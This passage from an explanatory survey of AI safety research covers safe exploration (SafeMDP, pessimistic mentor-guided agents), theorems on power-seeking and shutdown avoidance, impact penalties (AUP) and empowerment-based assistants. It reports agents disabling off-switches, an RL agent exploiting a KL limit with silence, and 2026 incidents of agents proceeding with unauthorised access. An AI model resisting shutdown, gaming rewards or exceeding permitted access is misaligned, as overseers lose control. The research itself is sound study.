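- **Reachability:** a single action leads to the new state from the safe set.
- **Return:** a path leads back to the safe set through states that also meet the safety condition.

The return condition keeps the agent out of places that are harmless to stand in but impossible to leave.

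The agent then looks for states where measuring the highest plausible score could enlarge the safe set. It goes to the one with the widest margin of error, measures the score there and repeats. It stops when no such states remain or when their margins of error are small enough.

### A small grid

Suppose a rover is exploring the ten squares below. The table gives their true safety scores, which are hidden from the rover. The threshold is 0, and the scores of neighbouring squares differ by at most 2. Square B1 lies below a ledge, so the rover can drop into it but cannot climb out. To keep the arithmetic simple, measurements are exact and the rover uses only the limit on change, without a Gaussian process.

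| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The rover starts on A1 and measures a score of 3. A2 and B1 must therefore score at least 3 − 2 = 1, so both are safe. But the rover could not return from B1, so it adds only A2 to its safe set. The remaining steps follow the same pattern.

| Square measured | Score | Other squares newly shown to be safe | Squares added to the safe set |
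|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | A2, B1 | A2 |
| A2 | 3 | A3, B2 | A3, B2 |
| A3 | 1 | none | none |
| B2 | 3 | B3 | B3 |
| B3 | 1 | none | none |

The rover stops with five squares. It has rightly stayed out of column 4, but it never reaches column 5, which is safe. It would have stopped in the same place if A4 had scored 1, because a score of 1 on A3 means that A4 could score −1. The rover can move only to squares it has already shown to be safe, so a gap one square wide is enough to stop it.

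Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP avoids unsafe states with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses. With the same probability, it eventually finds every state that an agent could show to be safe in this way. The proof needs a very wide margin of error, though. With the settings from their experiment and a 5% risk of ever entering an unsafe state, their formula gives a margin of more than 360 standard deviations after 100 measurements. A rover using that margin would probably hardly move, so in the experiment they used a much narrower one, intended to provide safety at each step but not over the whole run.

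### A simulated rover on Mars

The experiment used a height map of a real area of Mars, 120 metres by 70, divided into squares one metre wide. The simulated rover was based on a real one that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25 degrees, so the simulated rover could climb at most 47 centimetres per metre. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since a rover can often drive down a slope that it cannot climb. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

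In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. With the return condition removed, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move. When the rover always measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

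This is good evidence that the algorithm needs all its parts, but weaker evidence that it would be safe elsewhere. The test covered one area, and the researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. If the ground changes more abruptly than the model allows for, its predictions of safety may be wrong.

### Random outcomes and unknown objects

SafeMDP assumes that every move ends where the rover planned, which may not be true on sand or ice. In the small grid, a rover heading left from A2 to A1 could skid diagonally into B1 and never get out.

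*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to random outcomes. A move is acceptable only if every place it might lead to is safe and has a way back. The robot must eventually get back without leaving the safe states, however often it skids. This rules out the move from A2 to A1.

They also apply the method to a robot arm that must push past containers. The containers look identical but differ in weight and balance, and the arm must not tip any of them too far. The robot learns how each container reacts by recording its own position relative to that container, so what it learned from an earlier push still applies after the container has moved. An arm position counts as safe only if it is safe for every container.

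The table compares this method with a version of a 2019 successor to SafeMDP, which assumes that moves go as planned. Success means reaching the goal without breaking the safety limit.

| Simulated task | Trials per method | Success, older method | Success, new method | Unsafe, older method | Unsafe, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 35% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| Ground robot with continuous positions | 425 | 42% | 70% | 50% | 7% |
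| Arm among containers | 55 | 36% | 76% | 51% | 0% |

On the grid, zero failures in 80 trials is impressive because a move ended in the intended square only 35% of the time, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. With continuous positions, calculating a guaranteed way back would take too much computing, so Shinde and colleagues dropped the return condition. In about 23% of the continuous trials, the robot neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. Letting it gradually narrow its safety margin when it ran out of targets raised success from 70% to 88%, but also raised unsafe outcomes from 7% to 10%.

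The arm also loses the guarantee that it can return, since a container that moves can block the way back. In a demonstration, a real arm using the method pushed through Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam without knocking any over. A comparison program that moved the arm straight toward the goal toppled them. The demonstration covered only two arrangements of cans, and the method does not account for one object pushing another.

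*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes SOOPER, a method that starts from a cautious policy trained on recorded data instead of from a safe set. On a real race car, SOOPER learned to drive nearly as well as possible while staying within its safety limit throughout.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

All these methods need a measure of safety, but a company that uses an AI planner may not be able to list everything that could go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that relies instead on a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that people already trust.

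The agent works with many world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and what reward it will earn, after any series of actions. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates that probability as evidence comes in. To choose a policy, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models.

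Suppose a delivery planner has three world-models and must commit to vans or drones. The last two columns give the average reward it would earn, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Vans | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work as expected | 90% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A drone crash closes the company | 7% | 0.6 | 0 |
| The city bans vans | 3% | 0 | 0.9 |

An ordinary planner would choose drones, which earn 0.84 on average, compared with 0.58 for vans. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also chooses drones. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two models. The worst case is 0 for drones and 0.6 for vans, so the agent chooses vans. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models, and both choices have a worst case of 0, so it hands the decision to its mentor.

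The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor would get 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers when the random amount is below 0.2, which has a 10% chance.

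### Three results about the pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor. As evidence accumulates, all the models the agent still considers, including the most pessimistic, make nearly the same predictions as the true one. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

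The second result is that the chance of deferring falls towards zero, since the mentor eventually has little extra reward to offer.

The third concerns events that have never happened. If a program can recognise such an event within set limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause its first occurrence. The proof uses a "twin" of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent picks something else or defers.

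The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the probability the agent gives the true model at the start. Suppose w is 1% and c is one in a thousand. To make the probability at least 99%, β has to be 0.9999999. If the mentor acts first for long enough to raise w to 50%, 0.999995 is sufficient. More complicated events have a smaller c and need even more pessimism.

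The mentor only has to avoid causing disasters, not recognise them, and the designers do not have to list the ones they fear. But the theorem also applies to good events. If nobody has ever delivered a parcel by drone, a sufficiently pessimistic planner will probably leave the first drone delivery to its mentor.

The general version of this agent cannot run in practice, because it would have to weigh an enormous range of possible worlds and plan for each. Cohen and Hutter note that the agent is practical only when the set of world-models is very simple. The performance results do not establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

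### What each design rules out

SafeMDP rules out everything beyond an unsafe gap and everything without a way back. A mission planner might accept a one-way trip into a crater at the end of a rover's life, but SafeMDP would never allow it. The pessimistic agent doesn't require a way back. If an operator who knows of a ramp drives the agent across the gap, the crossing is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may later cross alone.

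SafeMDP can explore new ground without a person, as long as the ground resembles what it has already measured. This works for a rover because the map shows how far each new square is from the old ones. It does not help with the undiscovered actions that an MDPU's explore action might reveal, because no map shows how close they are to known actions. The pessimistic agent can learn such an action only if its mentor uses it.

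An agent can return to an earlier position without undoing what it has done. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal could leave, but nobody could reverse the access. A return condition for software therefore has to cover the agent's effects on other people, such as messages, payments and deleted files, as well as its own position. If nobody can reverse an action's effects, the agent needs good evidence that the action is safe before taking it.

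### Why imitating people does not ensure caution

A simpler form of caution is to keep an agent close to what people would do. Developers of language models often train one model to imitate people, then penalise the final model for departing from this imitator. They usually measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the final model's probability for a behaviour to the imitator's, averaged over the final model's own behaviour, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

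Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that keeping an agent close to an imitation of people fails when the imitation is uncertain. Suppose people would never take some action in a new kind of situation. A careful imitator that has not seen such situations can't rule the action out, so it might give it a probability of one in 1,000. If an agent then always takes the action, its KL divergence from the imitator is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while its divergence from people is infinite. A quantilizer that uses an imitation as its base distribution has the same weakness, since picking from the top 1% of actions could raise this action's probability from 0.1% to 10%.

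Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, the agent can switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and adds little KL divergence from the imitator. More training data helps very little, because simple new situations keep turning up. Self-driving cars, similarly, still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

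Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and a second program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited its departure from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing most of the time. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half a point. Starting the silence used much of the agent's limit, but continuing it used little more. Another language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one.

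A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the original model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit unlikely but simple behaviour in an imitator, but not that such an agent would turn to dangerous plans. The researchers consider the systems they used too weak to test that part of the theory.

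The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the person answers an email and 0.1 that they delete it, while another gives answering a probability of 1. The imitator then answers with probability 0.9, never deletes, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. If one of the models describes the person correctly, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can improve on it.

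### How often a cautious agent has to ask

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent of 2020 and avoids that limit by letting the agent pursue reward directly most of the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a very low reward, −L, so after a long run of good rewards the agent has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

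For example, suppose L is 100 and a familiar action earns 0.6. The agent gives a new action a 99% chance of earning 0.9 and a 1% chance of earning −100. The new action is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.11, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

Mentors also take over at random times, so the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with the best of several mentors, and they bound how quickly this happens, which the 2020 paper could not do. They also prove that no sufficiently simple event happens for the first time through the agent's own choice. Like the earlier agent, this one is an ideal that no computer can run exactly.

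The schedule in the proof also requires a lot of help from mentors. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current step's. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions after a million steps and about 26% after a billion.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, combine a mentor with SafeMDP's idea that similar situations call for similar actions. They show that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm, both the agent's shortfall in safety compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero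 as the run gets longer.

The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues keeps a record of situations in which the mentor has shown what to do. Before the agent takes an action, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. Unlike SafeMDP, the algorithm needs no map or safety score, only a way to tell how similar two situations are.

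The number of questions depends heavily on how many features it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the proof allows an agent to ask its mentor for help on a share T^(−1/(2n + 2)) of its steps, where T is the number of steps and n the number of features. Over a million steps, that is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. These are upper limits, and a good agent might ask far less often. But describing an office task could easily take hundreds of features, and the limit would then allow questions on almost every step.

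## Whether keeping options open amounts to seeking power

SafeMDP's return condition makes the rover safer by keeping a way back open. But a planner that protects its own options might also try to stop people from switching it off, because it would have no options left once it was off.

This worry rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, later work added optionality, which means staying in positions that keep many future goals achievable. Sceptics replied that machines need not share such human instincts. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by working out which actions are best for most possible goals in a Markov decision process.

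### POWER as an average over goals

Their measure, POWER, is the average ability to achieve many different goals from a given state. To calculate it, imagine giving the agent a random goal and letting it pursue that goal as well as possible, then average the results over all the goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a randomly chosen reward function, which represents the goal, and R(s) is the reward for state s. V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect under R starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. As before, γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current step's. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over endless steps into an average per step.

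Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down stays in one end state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can move straight to either of two end states picks the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With n end states, the chance that every reward is below x is xⁿ, so the best reward averages n/(n + 1). Nine end states give a POWER of 9/10.

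Suppose a delivery planner must choose permanently between two depots. The first allows only delivery by van, and the second lets the planner settle on any one of nine other methods. Each of the ten methods is equally likely to be the best, so the second depot offers the best one nine times in ten. A planner that always chooses the second depot earns 0.9 on average, hardly less than the 0.91 it would earn if it could choose among all ten methods.

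The nine-in-ten figure applies only to someone who knows nothing about the planner's goal. If the van method is known to be worth 0.95, the chance that at least one of the other nine methods beats it is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹), so the narrow path is usually better.

### Why the wider path wins for most goals

The theorem itself doesn't need independent or uniform rewards. Take three end states, with A on the left and B and C on the right. If A and B swap rewards, any goal that makes A best becomes one that favours the right. Different goals remain different after the swap, so the goals that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right. For example, there are three ways to give one end state a reward of 1 and the others 0, and two of them favour the right.

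More generally, a wider state contains a copy of a narrower state's possibilities if, after some pairs of states swap labels, the agent can do everything from the wider state that it could from the narrower one. Turner and colleagues prove that the wider state then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards to states give more POWER to the wider state as give more to the narrower one.

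Under similar conditions, moving towards the wider set of possibilities is also best for most reward functions. Suppose that going left in the video game Pac-Man means running into a ghost and staying on the "game over" screen forever, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Staying alive is then best for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real score. The same argument applies to shutdown if the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

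But the action with the most POWER is not always the best one. In one example, an agent can end up in any of three places. One action keeps all three within reach, for a POWER of 3/4, and another leads more directly to two of them, for a POWER of 2/3. The action with less POWER is still best two-thirds of the time, because the other is a detour unless the third place is the best.

### More actions, kept options and control over people

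A planner can be given more actions, choose to keep its actions available, or gain control at people's expense. These three things are easy to confuse.

Giving a planner more actions cannot lower its POWER if the old ones still work as before, since it can ignore the new ones. This follows from the definition of POWER, and we can't infer from it what the planner will do. But new actions can change the share of goals for which shutdown is best. If a planner can either shut down or settle into one other end state, shutdown is best for half of randomly chosen goals. If new tools let it settle into eight more end states, shutdown is best for only one in ten. A tool that only gives a quicker way to the same end state, like the delivery company's fourth route, doesn't change this share.

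The standard measure also counts actions the agent doesn't know how to find. Turner and colleagues point out that some lottery ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say a buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version, based on the best behaviour the agent knows. In an example with five end states and uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the end states and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. By this measure, a robot that discovers a new way of walking becomes more powerful, so an increase in POWER can be harmless.

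The theorem supports the claim that planners will keep their actions available, but only for optimal policies, under most reward functions, in environments with the right structure. It does not show that planners will gain control at people's expense, because the model contains no people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it. Resisting shutdown comes closest to gaining control at people's expense, since it takes away their ability to stop the planner.

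Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which nobody's power comes at another's expense. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and everyone would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend can bring about any outcome, so each has complete power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and are unwilling to defer to one another. A planner that tries to keep running when its operators want to stop it is in this kind of contest.

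### Trained agents and unfamiliar situations

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents don't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. It is enough that their decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Many procedures are retargetable, and a useful training method has to be, because developers want to train agents for different tasks.

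Training also narrows the goals an agent might have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

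Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards in unfamiliar states have no effect on behaviour in training, so reassigning them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If n such states are close enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. For nine states, that fraction is again 9/10.

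Whether a state is close enough to count depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If the agent can reach a state at step k and then stay there, the state counts when γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ) is more than 1. This includes states up to 22 steps away with γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away with γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent has more reasons to avoid shutdown.

This result is closer to real AI systems than the original theorem, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent must learn a definite goal, every goal that fits its training must be equally likely, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Real training probably makes some goals more likely than others, even when all of them fit the data. If it makes goals that lead the agent to accept shutdown more likely, the fraction n/(n + 1) is misleading.

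### When two positions have different kinds of power

Tarsney tests the claim in a more general setting, where an agent makes a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. He assumes almost nothing about its goals except that it has some preference and that every reassignment of its preferences among the outcomes is equally likely. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

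In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and something more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the wider position. If the wider position also improves on the narrower one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. These results partly support the idea that survival and information are useful for most goals, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and one with free information can ignore it.

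Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose. The proof compares two positions that give an agent different kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/9 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

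| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome except one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please favors protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please favors a better chance of the best. Nobody can say which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is.

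Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents seek power has some truth to it but may not help much in predicting their behaviour. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is at least nearly as good as any other for every goal, so the trade-off between kinds of power largely disappears. For an agent among many rivals of similar strength, seeking power has greater drawbacks and smaller benefits. The prediction is therefore weakest for ordinary office software and strongest for a hypothetical system far more capable than everyone around it.

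### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that warnings about AI catastrophe conflate several claims. Power may be useful for many goals even if agents don't pursue it, and agents may pursue some power but not enough to disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

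Thorstad also objects to counting possible goals to infer what an agent is likely to want. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of these two outcomes produces a robber, but this doesn't mean that the helper could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more swapped versions without making the helper more dangerous. This is a serious problem for any prediction based only on counting. Krakovna and Kramar's version avoids it only in part, because it limits the count to goals that fit the training but treats all of those as equally likely.

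The count also depends on how someone describes the environment. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If there are nine end states outside Dreamland and 91 inside it, an agent with a randomly chosen goal will prefer Dreamland 91% of the time. If agents would really behave this way, designers have an easy way to make them accept something very like shutdown. If they wouldn't, because they would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about proxies has a similar weakness, since it depends on how finely outcomes are divided.

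Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits better than the simple agents in most examples of misaligned goals. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act. In the hospital and wallet incidents of 2026, OpenAI's models questioned in their reasoning whether they should go ahead, then did. They were trying to finish a task, though, not take control of anything, so these cases don't show catastrophic power-seeking.

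Thorstad's objections show that the theorems don't establish a high probability of catastrophe, but that doesn't mean the probability is low. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Estimating that chance requires evidence about the goals that training produces, which neither side can get by counting reward functions.

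### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

Designers could also try to remove the incentive to gain power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its ability to reach other goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

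R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares the best total reward it could expect after taking the action with the best it could expect after doing nothing. PENALTY is the sum of the sizes of these differences, whether they are gains or losses. SCALE is the sum, across the auxiliary goals, of the best total reward it could expect after doing nothing.

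The losses matter because an agent that breaks a vase can no longer pursue any goal that needs the vase, possibly including the one its designers intended. The gains matter because an agent that is about to be switched off can improve its prospects for every auxiliary goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would let it do so.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 random auxiliary goals.

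| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Penalty for losses only | Full AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | failed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | failed | failed | passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | passed | passed | passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

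In the off-switch test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so it passed by letting itself shut down with the task unfinished. To pass, it had to look several steps ahead. A simpler version of the agent failed. It compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so the measured difference was only one step's reward. With the experiment's discount factor (γ = 0.996), a comparison with actual shutdown would have given a difference of up to 250.

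In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, even though they contained no information about crates or people. Turner and colleagues suggest that the ability to reach one goal is usually correlated with the ability to reach others. But each grid had only dozens of states and one side effect.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*) used a much harder test called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow or die. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the side effect was damage to green patterns, which did not affect its reward. The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had generated from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

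| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating grey cells | 28% | higher |
| Creating grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Creating grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Avoiding side effects therefore doesn't always reduce performance, though the benefit varied a lot between tasks. In further runs of the first task, AUP earned 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half the side effects. The main comparison tested agents in the environments they had trained in. AUP also doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

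### Would the penalty block a harmless new tool?

The penalty doesn't depend on whether an increase in ability is harmful. Suppose a drone company offers the delivery planner a contract, and the offer expires today. If the planner does nothing, its expected rewards for the auxiliary goals add up to 10. The contract would also help it deliver medicine, inspect roofs and film traffic, and would change those rewards by a total of 4. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 4/10, or 0.27. If the contract adds 0.2 to the planner's ordinary reward, the planner will turn it down, even if every customer would welcome drones.

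A narrow tool incurs a much smaller penalty. A program that finds routes through the industrial estate might change the auxiliary rewards by 0.3, for a penalty of 0.02. Tools that are quick to add and remove also incur small penalties. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in at most k steps in either direction, the value it can attain for any goal differs between them by at most 1 − γᵏ of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 2% for two steps and 63% for 100. In SafeLife, AUP penalized the agent little for moving crates, while a penalty for every change to the grid hindered it.

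Timing also affects the penalty. If the planner could sign the same drone contract on any day, it would lose only a day's use of the drones by doing nothing today, so signing would incur only a small penalty. This allows the agent to acquire harmless tools, but it could also gradually collect dangerous ones without ever incurring a large penalty. The penalty works best against sudden gains that the agent would miss by doing nothing, such as escaping shutdown.

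Choosing λ is also difficult. In the small grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, against a reward of 1, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. Its method raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. The method has to observe harm to adjust, so it suits frequent, minor mistakes better than a single catastrophe.

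Turner, who helped develop both the theorem and the penalty, presents AUP in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop it from seeking power. AUP also measures only the agent's own abilities. A tool that hides cheaper delivery choices from customers might barely change what the planner can do, and would then incur almost no penalty. To detect that harm, the planner would have to measure what customers can do.

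## Assistants trained to give people more control

A common measure of what people can do is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005. They treated actions as messages that an agent sends into the future. Its empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

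A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If a person in a corridor can enter only one room, they end up there whatever they do, so their actions carry 0 bits of information. If two rooms are open, their choice between them gives 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four open rooms give 2 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit.

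The outcome also has to depend on the person's choice. If a porter sends them to one of the four rooms at random, they could end up in any room, but their empowerment is 0. If there are two rooms and the chosen door leads to the wrong one 10% of the time, their empowerment is about 0.53 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add that an agent must be able to sense its influence, so four rooms that the person cannot tell apart count as one.

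### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant can raise a person's empowerment from 1 bit to 2 by clearing furniture away from two blocked doors, without being told which room the person wants. Empowerment doesn't depend on goals, unlike POWER, which averages an agent's success over many goals.

Giving people more control is useful because their goals are hard to infer and can change. There is also a mathematical argument for it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) cites a result that if rewards are spread evenly over all states, empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward an agent can expect. But this is an average over goals, and someone who only wants to enter a room that is already open gains nothing when an assistant clears the doorways to other rooms.

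### Where a coding assistant should stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These often propose a long block that contains one wrong assumption, and the programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the mistake. The training method, Empower, uses existing programs to teach an assistant where to stop:

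1. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model reads the part before the cut and estimates how probable each following token was.
3. Empower multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest stretch of text whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. It might complete the first line of a loop and stop where the programmer has to decide what the loop does.

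A token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than the uncertainty about the token itself, so this uncertainty limits how much typing it can empower the programmer. If everyone would type the same thing next, typing it gives the programmer almost no control, and the assistant can do it instead. But a token that is hard to guess doesn't always give the programmer much control. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does. Predictable code can also be wrong, since a line that 95% of programmers would write is not what the other 5% want, and they have to notice the mistake.

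Training requires no ratings from people and no questions to the user. In the experiments, the "existing text" was one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming problems, including failed attempts. The language model that wrote these solutions later simulated the programmer.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion, then add up to 10 tokens of its own. The table shows the percentage of 554 competition problems the programmer solved. The main baseline is an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens from any starting point.

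| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | 20-token baseline | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
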